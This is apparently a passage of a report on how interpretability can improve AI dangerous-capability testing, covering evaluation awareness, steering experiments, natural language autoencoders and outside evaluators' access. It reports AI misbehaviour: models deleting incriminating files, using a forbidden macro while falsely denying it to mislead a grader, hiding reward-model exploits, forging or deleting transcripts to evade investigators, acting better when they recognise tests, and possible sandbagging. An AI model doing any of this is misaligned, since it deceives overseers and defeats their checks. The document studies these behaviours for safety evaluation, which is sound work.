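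Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps this level and recommends stronger security for models that reach it, but still describes it as exploratory. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably add to severe, large-scale harm. Judging this requires evidence about people. King (2026) says in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google bases its manipulation tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the kind of human study that Akbulut and colleagues ran.

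Probes fit better with OpenAI's preference for monitoring models after release. A monitor only has to detect attempts at manipulation, and a company can read activations from its own models while they talk to users. But reading the conversations may be enough. Velez and colleagues point out that secret persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could look for it. Their chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. By the same calculation as for the 300 failures, an auditor who read 87 random conversations would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention.

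Recognising a campaign would take more work than finding one mention, because this chatbot argued for basic income with some users and against it with others. A company might have to screen millions of conversations to see the pattern, and a probe could screen them with less computation than a second language model. The company would first have to show that the probe works on real users talking to the model it monitors.

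## How can looking inside improve the tests themselves?

Interpretability is easier to defend when testers use an internal reading only to decide what to change in a behavioural test, then judge whether the model is dangerous from the new test's results. A false alarm then wastes some work but doesn't lead them to label a safe model dangerous. If the reading misses something, they still have the original test, as long as they don't treat a reading that finds nothing as reassurance.

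### Does the model recognise the test?

Evaluation awareness is easy to find when a model writes it down. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, published with the model in 2025, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to act unethically. The model called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. For the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model had often said it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

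A model's silence about being tested is harder to interpret. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on scenarios of this kind and found that most almost never mentioned a test. Some may have believed the scenario was real, and others may have recognised the test without saying so.

Anthropic investigated whether unspoken awareness affected Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between activations on pairs of short prompts, for example one stating that the assistant was being tested and one stating that it was having a conversation. The researchers then steered the model away from each direction in turn and reran the 100 scenarios.

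Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. The rate of misbehaviour was zero without steering. With steering, it stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5% for most directions, and the highest rate was 8–9%. In one scenario, the model originally refused to delete incriminating files before a compliance scan and didn't mention a test. It deleted them when the researchers suppressed the direction for testing.

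Damaging a model could also make it behave badly, so Anthropic steered along ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones and saw no misbehaviour. The control is good but incomplete, because the four directions that came from pairs of prompts had different strengths. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, or that steering had made the model reason less carefully. In the file-deletion case, the model did not discuss the deletion, which was unusual for natural misbehaviour.

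The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppressing awareness raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, or only one or a few runs. Misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Even the largest increase on the original 100 scenarios left Sonnet 4.5 below its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that steering test awareness in open models could also change how far they complied with harmful requests.

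These experiments show that a score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test. They do not show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the steered model is not the one people use. Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic tests, and that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough.

### Putting activations into words

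Steering requires researchers to choose a direction first. The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic also used on its cyber incidents, starts without one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation h and writes a description z in English. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

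‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. A description that omits something important makes the activation harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations, so the descriptions left out a substantial part of it.

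Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response as showing awareness if any description indicated a test. More than 5% of responses showed awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

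Of 50 ordinary programming sessions examined for comparison, two (4%) were flagged, both conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate for ordinary sessions could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%, so a figure just above 5% on one evaluation is weak evidence of awareness.

The percentage of responses flagged also depends on how many tokens are checked in each. If stray descriptions of tests occurred independently at 0.1% of tokens, checking 50 tokens would flag about 5% of responses, and checking 500 would flag about 39%. The researchers accept that the choice of 50 is arbitrary and that their percentages are useful only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

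Their best evidence comes from such comparisons. On all six evaluations they used for steering, the measured rate rose when they pushed the model towards test awareness and fell when they pushed it away. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same on every one, although several differences were within the margin of error.

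The method can still miss awareness of being tested. On a blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model had stated in writing, partly because the 50 tokens came from a response of several thousand. But even tokens next to the written statement had descriptions that did not mention a test.

It also invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because there is no known answer for what the model was thinking. The copy that writes the descriptions could be inferring more than the activation contains.

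The method needs a lot of computing power, which limits how widely testers can use it. Most of the training needed to apply it to an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. The method then generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so using it on every token of a transcript is impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and cyber tests can run to 100 million tokens.

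Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test takes fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the model might notice clues it had missed the first time, or answer dishonestly. These concerns are sensible, but they do not show how much better the autoencoder is.

### How common is awareness, and how much does it matter?

By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting in its audits internal signs that its models were aware of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal readings linked this awareness to the model's behavior. A score of 6 or higher meant that the readings linked it to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

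cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious omission. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of transcripts and that awareness shapes a choice in 43%. Without awareness, the model might misbehave in none of them. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%, the rate without it would be 45%.

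A simple behavioural experiment can narrow this range. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence described the task as part of a benchmark. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

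The experiment used no activations, and it measured the size of the effect, which the 43% figure does not show. But it covers only one sentence and one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it work this out. Such experiments are most useful on tasks where the model seems to recognise the test without any hint, and internal readings can help testers find those tasks.

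Internal readings can also show which part of a test to fix. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* used probes and steering, and found that a model's awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing "metacognitive" instructions, which tell a model to reflect on its own thinking, from the system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a task) eliminated this awareness even in capable models. A tester who added more convincing names and emails might therefore have been fixing the wrong part of the test.

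### What carries over to capability scores?

Most of these results concern propensity and do not show how recognising a test affects capability scores, such as those on biology questions. Recognising a test could lower a score if the model sandbags, raise it if the model tries harder, or leave it unchanged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two separate limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

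Models can recognise capability tests. When Opus 4.6 was working on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems, some descriptions of its activations named the benchmark. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured only awareness on these tests, not its effect on the scores.

Testers could measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its score by steering the model away from that awareness and running the test again. A lower score would be hard to interpret because steering can damage a model's reasoning, but a higher score would be much more informative, especially if steering just as strongly in random directions did not raise it. The same is true of tests that add noise to the model's weights.

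Rewriting the questions is probably better, since the model tested is then the same one people will use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote 11 evaluations, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A typical question gave measurements of an unknown compound and four lettered options. The new version was a message from someone who had just made the compound and wanted to know which of the same four it was. Because the correct answer is the same, testers can compare scores on the two versions question by question.

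### Did the model use the skill that the test measures?

A high score can also be misleading. Researchers once tested language understanding by giving a model two sentences and asking whether one followed from or contradicted the other. Lee and colleagues report that models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the sentences, so they could not have been comparing the two. Researchers found this shortcut by experimenting with the inputs, but Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability could reveal such shortcuts without anyone having to guess what they are and build a special test.

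In a small example from Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this explanation.

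If the test was supposed to measure how well the model used tools, a correct answer would have been misleading. But the model's behaviour had already exposed the problem, because the rigged tool could not have produced 491. The internal evidence explained what had happened, which would help a tester decide whether to use harder problems that the model could not solve alone.

Activations may be more useful when a model is trying to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code) in a programming task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but the autoencoder's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead one. A tester who saw this could search the code for macros instead of relying on the model's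 statement.

Before using a feature or probe to detect memorised answers, testers would have to validate it on questions they knew the model had seen and others they knew it had not. Detecting that a question is familiar would not be enough to show that the model memorised the answer, because it may have read the question before and still be able to solve it. Testers can check more directly by changing the details of a question and marking the new answer, which also catches shortcuts unrelated to memory.

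### Predicting answers to questions nobody has asked

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition based on this check. Participants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it correctly, and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. They must predict from the model's behaviour and internals whether it will still solve most of the changed versions. The organisers can generate as many versions as they need because mathematicians have written the steps of each solution as a small program.

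In early trials on one model with 8 billion parameters, a probe on the last token of the problem predicted the outcome with 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A method based on the model's internal signs of confidence while it reasoned reached 69% (±10 points).

Even the better method is far too weak to replace the changed problems, but it could help testers decide which ones to write first. Suppose a model answers 200 biology questions correctly, but half of those answers are fragile, meaning the model would fail if an expert changed the details. Experts have time to change only 100 questions. Testers should find about 50 of the fragile answers if they choose questions at random, and about 69 if they use a method that is 69% accurate on both kinds of answer. This improvement is useful, but it assumes that a method developed on mathematics works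 equally well on biology, which may not be true.

Štefánik and colleagues cite several earlier attempts to predict how models generalise, including Huang and colleagues (2025), who used models' internal circuits, and Li and colleagues (2025), who used attention patterns. The competition gets its correct labels by running the model on the changed problems, so inspection adds little where testers can do the same. It would add more where each new question takes an expert several days, or where the real task is too dangerous to set.

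### What has the test set missed?

Inspection might also reveal gaps in a set of questions. Testers could run the questions through the model and record every sparse autoencoder feature that activates. They could then do the same with a large collection of papers on the subject and look for

gap = features active on the papers − features active on the questions.

If the papers activate 20,000 features and the questions activate 15,500 of those, the questions miss 4,500. Many of these will be about writing style or names. Another language model could sort through the feature descriptions, and an expert could write new questions for the ones that matter. For example, a biology test might have many questions on growing viruses and none on storing them. The tested model's answers to the new questions, rather than its features, would then show whether it had the skill.

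A simpler method may work as well. An expert or a language model could compare the questions with the contents page of a laboratory manual, which requires no access to the model being tested. Comparing features is more useful if the tested model has learned something the manual leaves out, but sparse autoencoders are unreliable at finding rare concepts.

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this version on an invented academic paper about 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It had learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this.

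Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help the agents. They had a feature for one of the biases, chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected it to the others. Natural language autoencoders helped the agents find the underlying cause, even without access to the training data. But they did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. This second result matters more for coverage analysis, which aims to find things nobody has thought to test.

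### When should developers run the expensive tests?

A developer cannot run a large uplift trial on every checkpoint (a saved copy of a model in training). Reading a few features from each checkpoint would take much less work. If the features related to a dangerous skill became more active, the developer could start the full test early.

Anthropic has compared checkpoints in this way, but for test awareness rather than a dangerous skill. As Sonnet 4.5's training progressed, four of the features Anthropic later suppressed became more active on its misalignment tests. An earlier checkpoint mentioned tests less often than the finished model and misbehaved slightly more. Suppressing test awareness also increased misbehaviour more in that checkpoint than in the finished model.

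The features were much less useful for predicting individual responses. Across 1,000 responses from the earlier checkpoint, they only weakly distinguished misbehaviour from good behaviour when the model had not mentioned a test. Anthropic also examined the checkpoints after the fact. To serve as a warning, a signal would have to rise long enough before the behaviour appeared for the developer to act.

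Internal signals can precede behaviour within a single response. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to the language well before the model wrote in it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Such signals are useful for finding the cause of a fault, but detecting a behaviour a few hundred words early is very different from detecting a dangerous skill weeks before it appears.

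Developers can also compare models without reading activations. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between two models by calculating

new score + α(new score − old score)

and choosing tokens from the result. With α = 0 this is the new model, with α = −1 it is the old one, and with α = 1 it doubles the change between them. Take a choice between just two tokens, where the probability of the worrying one has risen from 1% in the old model to 5% in the new one. With α = 1 it becomes about 22%, so testers would need far fewer samples to notice the change. When Anthropic compared Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 in this way, test awareness became more frequent and often appeared earlier in the response.

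The method also exaggerates harmless changes; for example, it made Sonnet 4.5 blunter. Internal signals can also mislead, because a change may come from the tool that reads them. In the experiment with Haiku 3.5, mentions of reward-model bias rose sharply about halfway through the autoencoder's training, although the model it was reading had not changed. The researchers do not know why. A developer that tracks an internal signal should therefore keep the reading tool fixed, or run each new version of the tool on old checkpoints too. A rise in the signal would be a reason to test early, but a flat signal would not justify cancelling a planned test.

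### A worked evaluation

A hypothetical biology test has 200 questions about failed laboratory procedures. The developer treats a score of 60% as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous threshold. A new model gets 96 right (48%). It refuses none of the questions and never mentions a test.

The testers apply a natural language autoencoder to 50 random tokens in each answer. In 60 of the 200 answers (30%), at least one description refers to an exam or evaluation, compared with 4% of ordinary scientific conversations of similar length. The testers notice that many of the flagged descriptions mention the lettered options and the formal wording. They do not conclude that the model is hiding anything.

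The testers therefore rewrite every question as a message from a researcher whose experiment has failed. Biologists who have not seen the scores check that each message keeps the original facts and correct answer. The testers also write a third version of each question, reworded but still in exam form, in case rewording alone makes the questions easier. Before running the model again, they record which comparisons they will make.

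| Version | Answers with signs of test awareness | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam | 30% | 96 (48%) |
| Reworded exam | 29% | 99 (49.5%) |
| Message from a researcher | 6% | 124 (62%) |

Compared with the original exam, the model gets 40 more questions right in the message version and 12 that it now gets wrong, a net gain of 28, or 14 percentage points. If b is the number gained, c the number lost and n the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is about

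1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ 7 percentage points.

The true gain is therefore probably between 7 and 21 points. The exam format was holding the score down. A likely reason is that the model recognised the test, though the messages might have helped in some other way, such as by prompting it to reason more carefully. Whatever the reason, a user could ask questions in the same way, so the developer reports 62% as the model's score and treats the model as having reached the threshold.

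Now suppose that the signs of awareness fall to 6% as before, but the model gets only 98 messages right, with 20 gained and 18 lost. The internal signal suggested a problem that the new test did not confirm. The score rises by one percentage point, with a plausible range from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7. The developer should report that the model showed signs of recognising the exam, that the new version removed most of them, and that a gain of more than 7 points is unlikely. It should not add points to the score because of the signal. If the original score had been 55%, a gain of 7 points would have crossed the threshold, and the testers would have needed more questions before they could say the model was below it.

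If the signs of awareness stay near 30% and the score does not change, the rewriting has failed and the question is still open. The testers could remove instructions from the system prompt, or fine-tune the model on half the questions and test it on the rest. Until they do, the developer should report the 48% as a score from a test the model may have recognised.

The score might also rise to 62% with the new wording even though the autoencoder found nothing in the original answers. The developer should then use the higher score and report that the internal check gave no warning.

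## Do developers and outside evaluators look inside models today?

Developers look inside their models, but mainly to judge whether a model has the aims they intended. They still base their published decisions about dangerous capabilities on what models do in tests and on what people achieve using the models.

### The evidence behind recent decisions

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, shows this division. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it gives real help to a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

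The judgement about CB-2 is that the model lacks the capability, and the evidence for it is behavioural. Anthropic ran exercises with people. It also ran automated tests in which the model had to design RNA sequences and predict which altered versions of a virus's shell could still package DNA.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other sets of tasks, one based on open-source software and one on Firefox. It did at least as well as Mythos 5, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin on the public version, whose safeguards block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones.

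| Evidence in the system card | Biology and chemistry | Cyber capability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioural tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People working with the model | Yes | No section | Yes, in pilot use |
| Analysis of the model's internals | No section | No section | Yes |

About four of the card's roughly 200 pages cover the model's internals, under a heading about how reliable the alignment assessment is. The card then discusses, in less than a page, whether the model might have sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on dangerous-capability tests. If Mythos 5.1 had sandbagged on the biology tests, the judgement about CB-2 would be much less reliable. Inspecting the model's internals could therefore support that judgement indirectly, by making it more plausible that the model didn't sandbag.

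Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's exercise with human participants, which had one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the same exercise with Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

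The 15-day figure and the participants' answers are guesses about what would have happened without the model, which a comparison group could have measured. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what result would have put it above. He also doubts that this kind of exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Adding a probe would not answer his question about the threshold, because Anthropic would also have to decide what probe score was too high.

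The evidence on manipulation had a different weakness. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed so easy that it couldn't separate strong models. Testing on real people would be the obvious remedy.

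Other developers have relied on similar evidence. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, tested its behaviour, and relied partly on the results when deciding to release it. Google bases its manipulation tests on human studies.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three threats: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It divides the argument about misaligned models into eight claims, which makes it easier to see what kind of evidence supports each one.

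The first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assessed Mythos Preview in April, gives an idea of these capabilities by considering how well the model can reason without writing anything down, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. This is a claim that a capability is absent, although it is part of an argument about the model's aims.

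The third claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour widely and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Anthropic's conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial | Somewhat unlikely |
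| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

"Very unlikely" is stronger than any of the four conclusions, so Anthropic needs them to be at least partly independent of one another.

Interpretability is used in the alignment assessment, where it seems to have played a small part so far. In April, Anthropic said its white-box work on recent models had given it a "limited" amount of reassurance. It wrote much more about the evidence from earlier models. It argued that those models could not have reliably hidden a misaligned goal through so much use. Since nobody saw warning signs of such a goal, Anthropic concluded that its training probably tends not to produce one. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger step up in capability than previous releases.

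The argument is reasonable, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a model good enough at concealment would not produce warning signs either. Anthropic would then have to rely more on inspection.

Model behaviour has changed Anthropic's risk assessment more than evidence from inside its models has. After the cyber incidents it disclosed over the summer, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

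### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities

The team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. In December 2026, its researcher Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, largely because it was disappointed with its more ambitious work. In explaining his own team's change, Lindsey puts more emphasis on a growing need for interpretability.

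Part of that need comes from the worry that newer models' written reasoning shows less of what they compute. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indicators of how easily a model's written reasoning can be monitored: how well the model reasons without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other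 models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

Government testers at AISI also report, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models they test before release.

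This trend affects some parts of dangerous-capability testing much more than others. A working exploit proves ability even if the model wrote no reasoning while producing it. But testers also read a model's reasoning to find out whether it recognised the test, took a shortcut or held back. As the reasoning becomes less informative, they will need other methods, which could include examining activations, changing the test or fine-tuning the model.

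Lindsey's other main reason is the need to investigate misbehaviour. Claude models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team now works on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise. The first two concern propensity. Lindsey's argument that present-day safety work needs interpretability therefore supports using it on misalignment, but gives little support to the idea that biology or cyber thresholds depend on it.

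### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators have mostly worked from documents, conversations and their own behavioural tests. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the private evidence it received consisted of internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

This kind of access can be enough to find serious faults. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". None of these criticisms required access to the model's activations. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

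METR's access has since grown. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access", so that outsiders could understand Anthropic's systems about as well as it does. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to the editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic also gave the team office space, company hardware, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team has.

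The term "employee-like" does not specify whether METR's evaluators can read a model's activations. Few employees of an AI company need to read them, and the evaluators could spend months on internal documents, test results and training records without doing so. But if Anthropic's risk-assessment team can run interpretability tools, METR may be able to run them too.

In November, OpenAI named four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each has its own agreed scope. The choice of Goodfire suggests that OpenAI wants some work on model internals, but an assessor's speciality doesn't show what OpenAI allows it to read.

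Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers still have to trust much of its reasoning without seeing the evidence. The same could happen with a finding based on a model's activations.

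The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a better argument for access to internals. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not even question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

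The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. The agents believed a scorer would read them and had researched how to forge or delete them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better forgeries. Henry concludes that the investigators mostly had the agents' own account of their actions, but accepts that the tools for examining what happens inside models during such an episode are still at an early stage.

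Access to the model afterwards would have solved only part of this problem. Investigators can recreate activations by running a model on its old transcript, but if the agent has altered the transcript, they will get the activations for the altered version. Saving the originals as the model runs would take a great deal of space. Take a model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers per activation, each stored in two bytes. Every token would need

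100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes,

so a cyber test of 100 million tokens would need 200 terabytes. The tokens themselves would take up less than a gigabyte. It would be much cheaper for the developer to keep a copy of the text where the agent cannot reach it, along with the model's weights, and recreate activations only for the parts that matter. That copy would also help investigators who never look at an activation.

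### How much access should outsiders have a right to?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* concluded that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it balances protecting trade secrets and private data against the need for standardised, efficient audits. The paper also proposes a framework for deciding when auditors should get more access, which brings its position closer to that of Casper and colleagues.

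That framework treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares it to legal procedure, in which a court presumes that the defendant is innocent unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn that presumption. When auditors test for dangerous capabilities, their starting presumption matters a lot. If they presume that a model is safe, one successful attack is enough to overturn that, and black-box access may be all they need to find it. If they presume that the model is dangerous, the developer has to support the claim that it lacks those capabilities, and auditors have a much better case for asking to fine-tune the model or read its activations.

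Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to help with monitoring after release by giving independent evaluators "adequate" free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its chain of thought, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. This is somewhat more than ordinary black-box access, but an evaluator could use all of it without reading the model's activations. The word "adequate" leaves room to argue about when more access is necessary. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes a similar practice, under the framework the company uses to comply with the Code and other rules, in which outside evaluators test versions with safety training, without it, or both.

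Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators have too little access to models. They compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. They note that European law already gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code and relevant data, and that outside reviews of high-risk medical devices often cover algorithms and training data. An independent evaluator with the same access as the developer could check the developer's claims about a model's internals, which nobody outside the developer can do at present.

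Evaluators with white-box access would still have to test a model in the settings where people will use it, because a model can do more with tools and documents, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. Tlaie and Farrell go too far when they say that such evaluators can find harmful capabilities whatever setting the model is used in.

Security is a serious objection to deeper access, because anyone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge this risk and distinguish several levels of access between black-box and full white-box. For example, evaluators might see only some activations, or run any analysis they like on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. In March 2025 they thought working on the developer's premises would be best but was not yet feasible. METR has since worked on site at OpenAI and Anthropic, so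 on-site work is now feasible at least for a few evaluators at companies that cooperate.

It may be harder to find enough people who are both qualified and independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A law could give evaluators authority that a company could not revoke, but it would not supply more staff, and it would also have to set a standard of independence, as the rules for financial auditors do.

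Interpretability methods are also immature, which is a good reason not to require a particular interpretability test. If regulators required models to pass a probe for dangerous knowledge, a model could pass because the probe was poor, and developers would have an incentive to train models that the probe did not flag. Immaturity is a weaker reason to refuse outside evaluators access to a model's weights. Evaluators who work with the weights on the developer's computers can fine-tune the model now and use interpretability as the tools improve.

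Tlaie and Farrell worry that early rules will shape what the industry considers normal, and that secretive practices will be hard to change later. They suggest starting with the most capable models and the highest-stakes uses. That would limit the cost and the number of people who handle sensitive models, but it would also concentrate the work on the models most valuable to steal.
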